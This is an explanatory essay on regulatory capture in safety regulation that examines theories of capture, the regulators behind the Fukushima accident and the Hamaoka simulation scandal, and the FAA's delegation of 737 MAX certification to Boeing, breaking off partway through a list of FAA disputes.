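# Regulatory capture in safety regulation: Fukushima, the Boeing 737 MAX and the lessons for frontier AI

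## What regulatory capture means when the regulator's job is safety

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to persistently serve the industry instead of the public. Economists and political scientists first developed the idea to explain problems with prices and competition, such as why fares stayed high or why new firms could not get a licence. Later writers applied it to disasters. A commission of Japan's parliament, the Diet, concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was a case of regulatory capture. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), co-written by the commission's chair, Kurokawa, recounts this finding. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, raised the question again because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had left much of the safety certification to Boeing. Whether either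 case was regulatory capture depends on what the term means and what counts as evidence for it.

### From keeping rivals out to keeping rules weak

The standard theory of regulatory capture comes from *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms can want four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. Every newcomer to the industry takes a share of a cash subsidy, which makes subsidies less attractive than they look, and control over entry avoids this problem. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start since the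 board was created in 1938.

Stigler argued that the public puts up with this because each voter has little reason to study a licensing rule, while the firms have a great deal at stake and can organise. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. They also think his evidence was thin. Stigler found that American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks, and he took this to mean that railways fought trucks only where the two competed, on short routes. But thinly populated states also have long hauls, and a heavy truck on an empty road endangers fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

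Safety rules usually give firms the opposite motive. A sea wall or an extra round of testing costs money now, so the firm wants less regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call the result corrosive capture: capture that weakens, delays or stops the enforcement of rules, as opposed to capture that uses rules to keep competitors out. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, judge that the corrosive kind is probably now much the commoner of the two, since health, safety and environmental regulation has grown so much. (The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, another contributor, would drop the word "capture" altogether for this reason. The editors keep it and widen the definition.)

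The two kinds of capture need different remedies. If a regulator protects an airline cartel, the legislature can abolish the regulator and let airlines compete, which is roughly what Stigler's followers recommended. But abolishing a lax nuclear inspectorate would give the industry the freedom from oversight that it had wanted from the start.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define with a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak as long as B − K − C stays above some cut-off η, meaning the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Capture is strong when C is large enough to push the total below η. With benefits of 100, costs of 30 and a cut-off of zero, capture stays weak as long as C is below 70. Strong capture of the corrosive kind may call for replacing the agency, though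 they suspect that strong capture is rare. For a safety agency, however, C consists largely of accidents that have not happened yet, so it is hard to see how anyone could measure it.

### Four routes to a lax regulator

Much of the recent argument about capture concerns the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated US offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers.

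The most familiar route to capture is through careers and money. Officials may hope for a later job in the industry, or may need the goodwill of legislators who control the agency's budget and listen to the industry (Shapiro, 2012, *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*). An agency may also get money directly from the firms it regulates. According to *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), the US Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from the savings banks it supervised and seemed to attract them with the promise of lax regulation.

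A regulator can also depend on the industry's data and expertise. The firm that designed a system knows it best, and governments struggle to match private salaries for the few people who could check the work. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, said that the regulators were "consistently outmatched" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). One result was a gap in the rules. Graham and Reilly (2011) told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that no federal regulation specified how to carry out the pressure test on the well's cement seal, and the people on the rig wrongly judged a failed test a success.

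The third route to capture opens when a legislature tells one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. MMS leased the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced the safety rules. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission: "From birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling."

Finally, regulators may come to share the industry's outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials believe people they identify with, whose status they respect or whom they meet socially, and they can end up serving an industry while sincerely trying to serve the public. In 2000, for example, electricity sellers were driving up prices in California, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had the evidence but read it as a genuine shortage. Rilinger's *Who captures whom?* (2021) traces the mistake to a picture of the market that utilities had brought to the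 agency in the 1980s. Those utilities later became the sellers' victims, so if Rilinger is right, looking for whoever gained from the error would have led to the wrong culprit.

### Delegation is a different thing

A regulator can lawfully delegate part of its work to others, including the regulated firm's employees. The FAA does this through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* gives other American examples: the Department of Agriculture lets slaughterhouse employees do parts of hog inspection, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts some employers from routine inspections if they take their own safety measures.

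Regulators have ordinary reasons for this. It saves public money and draws on expertise that the agency could not hire. It is also faster, because an engineer already working on a design can check a change without waiting for a government office to get to it.

Delegation concerns who does the regulator's work, while capture concerns whose interests that work ends up serving, so either can occur without the other. An agency that delegated most of its testing would not be captured if it audited the results with people who understood them and withdrew the authority when the work was poor. The Office of Thrift Supervision, on the other hand, allowed a lender, IndyMac Bancorp, to backdate an injection of capital so that the lender looked sounder than it was and escaped further restrictions. If that was capture, it happened without delegation, because the agency's own officials gave the permission.

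Brookings expects delegation to go wrong when the firm has reasons to keep information from the regulator, when the agency lacks the skill or staff to monitor the work, and when the firm has political influence over the agency. Only the last is capture in the strict sense, because a firm can also fool an honest, understaffed agency that it has no influence over. Delegation may still make capture easier, because agency engineers who stop doing an analysis can lose the ability to judge one, and the agency then has to take the firm's word.

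### What a finding of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted it.

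Carpenter and Moss propose a test with three parts. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute it. They should show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intentionally pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither motive nor benefit to the industry is enough on its own. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case that comes closest to meeting the test, but even there they find proof of the third part elusive. They accept that the test will miss some real cases of capture.

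Others use different tests for capture. Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, unless the agency can show that it could not have protected the public better. He reasons that most safety statutes require as much protection as is reasonable, while firms predictably want less. *Regulatory Capture* (Hempling, 2014) defines capture as an attitude in which the regulator has come to give more weight to who is speaking than to the argument. This definition excludes bribery, which Hempling classes as corruption, and does not require any action by the firm.

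Shapiro's presumption seems a sensible starting point for an inquiry but risky to rely on for a conclusion. In a technically complex field, an agency may keep adopting the industry's proposals simply because nobody else understands the equipment. In the political scientist Nolan McCarty's formal model, as Moss and Carpenter summarise it, such decisions can look captured even when the regulators are pursuing the public interest, and the outcome may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. The third part of the Carpenter and Moss test is meant to identify such cases.

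Shapiro treats the Minerals Management Service (MMS) as a clear instance of capture, but the political scientist Christopher Carrigan does not, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). MMS became notorious because officials accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. These scandals took place largely in the unit that collected revenue, which was centred in Colorado and separate from the safety regulators, who worked mostly near the Gulf of Mexico. Carrigan puts more weight on Congress, presidents and the public, all of whom wanted more domestic energy. Graham and Reilly's testimony partly supports both views. It describes a political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits, which often pushed the agency in the same direction.

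Political orders, then, can explain a lax regulator without capture. So can a shortage of staff, which Graham and Reilly also found at MMS. A third alternative is honest error, since regulators decide under uncertainty and, as Kwak observes, a bad outcome does not prove that the policy was bad. The last is deception by the firm. Rilinger suggests asking whether the regulator would have recognised the problem if it had received the missing information. If so, concealment may explain the failure; otherwise, the trouble lies in how the regulator understood its job.

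In practice these explanations overlap. Industry lobbying may be why an agency has too few inspectors, or why a minister gave the order. Even if the agency's mistakes all favoured the industry, that is weak evidence of capture, because an overworked inspector errs mainly by leaving things undone, which usually saves the firm money. How the agency responded after someone there noticed the hazard is probably better evidence. An official who knew of a danger and let the firm put off dealing with it cannot plead ignorance, and investigators can then look into who asked for the delay.

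### Why a clean record proves little

One might hope to skip all this and judge a safety regulator by its results. For rare accidents that does not work, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose a regulator has let a hazard go unaddressed, and that the hazard has a chance p of causing a disaster at any one plant in any one year. If plants and years are independent, the probability that n plants run for t years without a disaster is

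(1 − p)^(n × t).

If p, the chance of an accident at each plant each year, is 1 in 1,000, one plant has about a 97% chance of running for 30 years without an accident (0.999^30), and ten plants have about a 74% chance of all doing so (0.999^300). The lax regulator will therefore most likely be able to point to three decades without an accident.

If a strict regulator cut the same hazard to 1 in 100,000 per plant-year, its ten plants would have a 99.7% chance of going 30 years without a disaster. An observer who began with even odds on whether the regulator was lax or strict should, after 30 years without a disaster, still put the chance that it was lax at about 43%. A 95% chance of seeing the neglected hazard cause at least one disaster would require roughly 3,000 plant-years, or 300 years for ten plants. If one earthquake or software fault could strike several plants together, their records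 are not independent, and the lack of disasters is even weaker evidence that the regulator is strict.

People still draw comfort from such records. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported the oil spill commission's finding that years of profit without a major crisis had produced a false sense of security in offshore drilling, and that spending on safety had not kept up with the move into deep water. "After a long period of rolling the dice, our luck ran out," Graham told National Geographic (2011).

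Smaller mishaps are more frequent and should provide more evidence about safety, but the regulator often hears of them only from the firms. Graham and Reilly noted that American offshore drilling had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the lowest reported injuries. They took the contrast as a sign that many injuries went unreported.

An observer can learn far more from an accident than from the absence of one. Over 300 plant-years, at least one disaster is about 87 times as likely under the lax regulator in this example as under the strict one, so a disaster is good reason to think that someone neglected the hazard. It doesn't show why, because a captured, understaffed or deceived agency could have left the same hazard in place. Observers can distinguish these cases only by examining the record of what each party knew and did.

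## NISA and TEPCO before and after the Fukushima accident

Investigators compiled an unusually full record of the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators powered the cooling systems. The tsunami then reached about 14 metres at the site, which stood 10 metres above the sea, and flooded the generators, the switchgear and most of the batteries. Without power, the workers could not keep the fuel cool. Units 1 to 3 melted down, hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

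The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001, regulated the plant. It was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote the safety guidelines.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC, or the Diet commission), with ten members from outside government and TEPCO. The English summary, NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), reports that the commission heard 1,167 people over more than 900 hours. The full Japanese text, NAIIC's *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, gives 1,167 as a cumulative count, which includes a person again for each further appearance. The commission used its power to demand documents for 13 items.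 It could also ask the Diet to use parliament's investigative powers, but never had to, because every witness it needed cooperated.

### What TEPCO put off and NISA let pass

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guideline, and NISA told operators to re-check their plants against it. Engineers had designed Fukushima's oldest reactors in the 1960s for a ground acceleration of 265 gal, roughly a quarter of gravity. In March 2008 TEPCO sent NISA an interim report on Unit 5 that raised the figure to 600 gal and found the reactor safe. NISA accepted the report, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of the many pieces of equipment that mattered for safety.

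TEPCO had promised the final report for June 2009 but internally moved the date to January 2016. Its unfinished calculations already showed that the plant needed a lot of reinforcement, yet TEPCO had done none on Units 1 to 3 by the day of the earthquake. NISA knew that the re-check was running late and that the plant needed reinforcement, but it let TEPCO set the pace.

The earthquake itself may have done little harm. The Diet commission (NAIIC) did not rule out that it caused a small coolant leak at Unit 1, while the regulator that replaced NISA concluded in 2014 that the tsunami had knocked out the power. The delay in the re-check mattered either way because, according to NAIIC's Japanese report, the final stage was also supposed to cover tsunamis beyond the design assumptions.

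Both TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and that a wave higher than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core. NISA discussed the danger with TEPCO in private and kept no records. The official estimate came from a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which the power companies had improperly helped to draw up, and NISA adopted it without checking it. TEPCO cited a low calculated probability of a large tsunami as a reason not to act, which seems inconsistent with its refusal to do a full probabilistic safety assessment because the technique was too uncertain.

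*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) credits the later criminal investigation and trials with revealing that TEPCO's management had deferred tsunami measures, although the courts acquitted the executives. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Management asked for further study, and NISA received the figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. NISA can therefore say that it did not know the figure until then, but it had understood the general danger for five years.

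Rules for severe accidents, which are beyond what a plant's safety systems are designed to handle, were weak for an older reason. The most detailed history of these rules is *福島原発事故にかかわる原子力安全規制の課題* (2012), from a private inquiry, the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. In 1992 the ministry that later became METI asked operators to prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. It reasoned that strict regulation had already made such accidents practically inconceivable, and that the operators had the know-how. The operators finished their preparations in 2002, but these covered almost only failures that began inside the plant, such as equipment faults and human error. Earthquakes and tsunamis were left for later research, which stalled. In 2003 the government made ten-yearly safety reviews compulsory but dropped severe-accident measures from them, so regulators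 stopped checking these measures regularly.

Because the measures were voluntary, emergency equipment did not have to meet the standards set for ordinary safety systems. NAIIC found that some of it was likely to fail before the systems it was meant to back up.

### Who asked for the blackout rationale

The best-known evidence of capture at Fukushima is a regulator's request that operators write a report explaining why they need not consider a station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant). NAIIC's Japanese report attributes the request to the Nuclear Safety Commission and dates the resulting position to 1993. Its English summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist at the time, and says NISA had already told operators that they need not consider a blackout.

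The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that in October 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission's secretariat, then part of the Science and Technology Agency, asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why blackouts longer than 30 minutes needed no countermeasures. TEPCO replied that properly run plants would be safe enough, and the commission put TEPCO's text into its report. Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman at the time of the accident, later apologised.

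NISA inherited the assumption and defended it. After a blackout at a Taiwanese plant in 2001, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission brought up the risk of one in Japan. According to the private commission, a NISA official answered that Fukushima-type reactors could last at least eight hours without power, while Japanese grid failures usually lasted about 30 minutes. The discussion ended there. The official had considered only ordinary grid faults, not a disaster that would destroy the grid connection and the backup generators at once.

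The corrected account is still damning, though it fits the usual picture of capture less well. The regulator had apparently already decided, and then went to the industry for arguments to support its decision. The agency shared the industry's outlook, but there is little sign that the industry had to press for the result.

### Why the regulators gave way

The Diet commission (NAIIC) offered several explanations, not all of which amount to capture. One is that the regulators knew less than the companies did, and the commission's English summary even presents capture as a result of this lack of expertise. Ignorance might explain why NISA accepted the engineers' tsunami method without examining it, but not why NISA tolerated a known delay in work that it knew the plant needed.

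Another explanation for lax regulation is that NISA was part of METI. The Diet commission thought this made the agency reluctant to create new safety rules, since the ministry wanted nuclear power to expand. The US offshore drilling regulator had the same conflict of roles. In Japan, the conflict could have produced lax regulation even if TEPCO had never lobbied anyone, because the policy of expanding nuclear power came from the government.

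TEPCO lobbied mostly through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), the utilities' association. When the regulators began to favour compulsory severe-accident measures around 2010, FEPC pushed to slow their introduction. In negotiating plans that the Diet commission obtained, FEPC repeatedly set out two aims: the new rules must not cause trouble in lawsuits, and they must not force changes to existing reactors that would reduce their running time. These documents come close to the proof Carpenter and Moss demand, which is evidence that an industry deliberately sought weaker rules and had some success. The documentary evidence on the tsunami decisions is less clear.

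The regulators also had their own stake, because they had assured the public and the courts that the reactors they approved were safe. A stricter rule would have suggested that the old approvals were wrong, and anti-nuclear plaintiffs could have used it in court. Regulators and operators therefore both started from the premise that existing reactors must keep running. Because they wanted this for different reasons, it is difficult to say how much the influence of one over the other contributed. The English summary of the report calls the relationship a typical example of regulatory capture. The Japanese report is a little more careful. Its main finding is that regulator and regulated had swapped positions, and a footnote adds that the theory of capture can also account for this.

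The two versions also differ on TEPCO's relations with METI. One passage of the English summary describes TEPCO as "obeying and relying upon" the ministry. The corresponding Japanese passage describes TEPCO as exerting strong influence over energy policy and regulation while leaving officials to take the blame, and elsewhere the Japanese text compares it to someone pulling strings behind the scenes. Another part of the English summary agrees with the Japanese. So the commission seems to have concluded that TEPCO led the ministry more than it followed it, at least on regulation. During the accident itself, however, TEPCO's head office deferred to the government and even passed the prime minister's wishes on to the plant.

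The English and Japanese versions differ most in the chairman's preface. In English, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to Japanese culture, including reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Those words do not appear in the Japanese preface, where he blamed regulatory capture that developed as politicians, officials and business pursued nuclear power together. Ikeda, in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* (2012), objected that capture is a general problem and that American power companies lobby harder than Japanese ones. Ikeda argued that if Japanese character were the cause, nuclear plants everywhere else would count as safe.

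Ikeda's objection is a good one, though the Japanese preface also offers national explanations. It mentions nearly fifty years of one-party rule, lifetime employment and promotion by seniority, along with a "mindset" that took all this for granted. But these are institutions, which governments can change and investigators can compare across countries. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a 2013 comparison of four Fukushima investigations, sets the preface aside because it was the chairman's message and not necessarily the view of all the members.

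### Would a better regulator have prevented the accident?

The Onagawa plant, further north and closer to the earthquake's source, was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres and shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on ground 14.8 metres above the sea, and one of its lines to the grid also survived. Onagawa had the same regulator as Fukushima, which might suggest that the operator made the difference. The company chose the plant's height around 1970, three decades before NISA existed, so the comparison provides very little evidence about NISA. It does show that Japanese engineers in that period could insist on a wide margin, which weakens the cultural explanation.

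The Tokai Daini plant, south of Fukushima, is a better comparison. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the operator raised the wall around its seawater pumps. The work was almost complete when the tsunami came, and enough pumps survived to keep two of three emergency generators running. An operator regulated by NISA could therefore act on new information in time. However, the tsunami at Tokai Daini was much lower than at Fukushima, at a little over five metres.

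The private commission doubted that better severe-accident rules would have prevented the meltdowns entirely, since nobody in the 1990s or 2000s had a mature method for calculating tsunami risk. But it thought that planning for external hazards could have reduced the damage by letting workers inject water and vent the reactors sooner. It blamed the failure to broaden the safety measures more than the decision to keep them voluntary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an American order required every nuclear plant to have equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the utilities. The Diet commission, more confident than the private one, thought that doing so might have prevented the accident.

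In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to one that the state was not liable for damages sought by about 3,700 people over the accident. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the tsunami risk, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to match its 2008 estimate. In that estimate, the main flood came from the south-east. The actual tsunami was far larger and also came over the eastern side of the site, so the wall would not have kept the water out. The majority did not rule on whether the government should have foreseen the danger.

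Justice Mamoru Miura argued in dissent that the government should have ordered protective measures, which could have included watertight doors and rooms as well as a wall, and that these would probably have prevented the accident. The disagreement is about what a competent regulator would have demanded. The majority assumed that a wall was the normal remedy, as it was in Japanese practice at the time. But NISA had helped to set that practice. If the industry's influence kept it narrow, then judging NISA against it partly excuses the regulator by its own low standards. The ruling settles the state's legal liability and gives some reason to doubt that one timely order would have saved the plant, but it does not clear NISA of capture.

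### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet commission made seven recommendations. It called for a new regulator, independent of the operators, politicians and the ministries that promoted nuclear power, and a permanent parliamentary committee to supervise it. Under its proposals, officials who joined the regulator could not return to those ministries, and the regulator would publish records of its dealings with operators. The commission also wanted the law to apply new safety standards to old reactors. The remaining recommendations dealt with crisis management, residents' health, TEPCO's governance and further independent inquiries.

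In September 2012 the government replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the Ministry of the Environment. New standards followed in July 2013. Severe-accident measures became compulsory, as did backfitting, the upgrading of existing plants to meet new rules. These requirements closed the legal gap that had let TEPCO decide for itself whether to reinforce its plants.

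In 2018, Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes cosmetic and wrote that the NRA had not shown enough independence or transparency. They noted that the House of Representatives had invited members of the Diet commission to only one hearing since the report, and that the upper house had done nothing substantial. They also cited a 2016 review by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose leader complained that Japanese inspectors could not go where they wanted at any time. Staffing was another weakness. The NRA began with about 500 employees, compared with roughly 3,000 at its American counterpart, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*.

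Kurokawa was judging what had become of recommendations he had helped to write, and some of the later evidence goes against him. Japan introduced a new inspection system in 2020 that gave inspectors freer access. That year Kyushu Electric had to shut down the two reactors at its Sendai plant because it missed the NRA's deadline for anti-terrorism facilities. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. It is hard to imagine NISA doing either. But parliamentary supervision has stayed weak, and a 2023 law moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the NRA's legislation to METI's.

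### Hamaoka

The Hamaoka plant stands on the coast of central Japan, above the zone where seismologists expect a great Nankai Trough earthquake. It has been shut since May 2011, and its owner, Chubu Electric, applied to restart Units 3 and 4. To get permission, the company had to show the NRA how strongly the ground might shake. In September 2023 the NRA broadly accepted the company's figure of 1,200 gal.

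Chubu Electric simulated the shaking with a method that uses random numbers, so each run produces a somewhat different wave. It told the NRA that it ran 20 simulations for each case and used the wave closest to their average. In fact, its staff produced many sets of 20 and chose the set whose representative wave suited them. From about 2018 they also picked a wave that was not the closest to the average, then selected 19 others to make it the closest.

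A little arithmetic shows how much such a choice can matter. Suppose someone generates m sets at random and keeps the one with the mildest representative wave. The chance that at least one of them falls in the mildest fraction q of all possible results is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

With m = 20, this chance reaches one half when q is about 3.4%. The chosen wave would then have an even chance of being milder than about 97% of the representative waves that a single honest draw could give. Each set of 20 would still look normal to anyone who saw only that set.

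The NRA learned of the practice from an outside tip in February 2025 and began questioning the company that spring. Chubu Electric publicly admitted the problem in January 2026 and announced an outside investigation. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the practice fabrication, and the agency stopped its review and inspected the company's headquarters. Possible penalties include rejecting the restart application and revoking the reactors' permits.

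Rilinger asks whether the regulator would have recognised the problem if it had had the missing information. At Hamaoka it fairly clearly would have, since the NRA halted the review once it had the information. NISA, by contrast, knew of the tsunami danger for five years and ordered nothing. Hamaoka therefore looks more like deception than capture. Still, the NRA had accepted the key number without seeing the simulations that Chubu Electric threw away. To catch this kind of selection, it would have needed a log of every run with its random numbers, or enough staff to run the simulations itself.

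## The FAA, Boeing and the certification of the 737 MAX

An airliner needs two approvals before it can carry passengers in the United States: a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending a type certificate first issued in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

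NISA made its own decisions about Fukushima, even if they were poor ones, but Boeing's employees made most of the safety findings for the MAX on the FAA's behalf, as American law allows. The fullest account of this arrangement is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, then the majority, wrote it after an 18-month investigation and called the FAA's weak oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture".

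### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

The FAA delegates this work through its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which it created in 2005. Boeing first submits certification plans, which list the rules that apply to a design and explain how the company intends to show that it meets them. The FAA then chooses which findings to keep for its own engineers. It is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety and to delegate what is low-risk and well understood. For a delegated item, Boeing's engineers do the tests and analysis, and an authorized representative, a Boeing employee with permission to act for the FAA, decides whether the item complies with the rules. The agency reviews some of this work and issues the type certificate.

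Under ODA, Boeing appoints the representatives as well as paying and supervising them. In the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers itself. Many of them were also paid by a manufacturer, so the conflict of interest is not new, but each had an FAA contact who oversaw their work and dealt with them regularly. Under ODA, Boeing managers and advisers pass information between the representatives and the FAA, so the agency's specialists handle fewer inquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers in the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped making the decisions the FAA would make, and that this check had gone.

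The FAA had few people to oversee all this. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that the FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer, and the FAA engineers also had to do the certification work the agency had kept. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that the office put few resources into oversight.

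According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. Newspapers often report a figure of 96%, which an FAA official gave the *New York Times* in 2019. That figure covers Boeing's certification work in general in 2018, the year after the MAX's approval. FAA data for that year show that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

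All these percentages count tasks, so a routine check on a cabin fitting counts as much as the safety assessment of a flight-control system. An agency could reasonably delegate 87% of the tasks if it kept the 13% that mattered most for safety. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated that too.

### MCAS on its way to approval

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

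In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control software, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance is to assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but House investigators found no evidence that it told the FAA.

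Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that the employees at the meeting had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

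The formal safety assessment rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, this rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the underlying sensor fault, which in the accidents also set off several alarms.

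In March 2016, after flight tests had shown poor handling near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let a single activation move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with about 0.6 before. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He later told House investigators that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

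The FAA's knowledge of the change varied from office to office:

| FAA office | Part in the certification | Knowledge of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversaw the ODA unit and had delegated the MCAS findings to it | None until after the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Decided what training pilots needed | None until after the Lion Air crash |
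| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Sent test pilots to check the aircraft's handling | Knew, but did not tell the other offices |

Insurance Journal (2020), citing a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, also reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the wider range of MCAS. The FAA issued the type certificate on 8 March 2017, although its oversight office had never reviewed the final version of the system.

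### What the representatives kept to themselves

House investigators documented four cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. One involved the 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS, and another involved the ten-second simulator result, which at least four representatives knew about. In 2016 a representative also asked whether pilots could handle repeated MCAS activations and what would happen if the system received faulty sensor data. Colleagues largely dismissed these concerns, but in both crashes faulty sensor data triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not regain control.

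The fourth matter was a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing found in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. A representative accepted a plan to put off the repair until 2020, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledged that some of this silence broke no FAA rule. Representatives had to judge whether a design complied with the regulations, but they did not have to report every concern. That gap is serious in a system that relies on them to notice what the FAA cannot. It is a failure of delegation rather than regulatory capture, because Boeing did not need influence over the FAA to keep its own employees quiet.

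A Boeing survey from November 2016 suggests why they stayed quiet. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The committee's staff describe the first result inconsistently, once as pressure that representatives had "experienced" and elsewhere as "potential" pressure that they perceived. The percentages also exclude representatives who did not respond. Still, it is a bad sign that more than a quarter of respondents were afraid to report pressure, since their job is to report problems.

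### The experts whom FAA managers overruled

The committee's best evidence of capture concerns FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own engineers. It describes three disputes:

- **The MAX's rudder cable.** FAA specialists thought that debris from an exploding engine could cut it. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, opposed accepting Boeing's design, but management accepted it.
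- **Lightning protection on the 787.** Boeing stopped fitting a copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in the wings. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.
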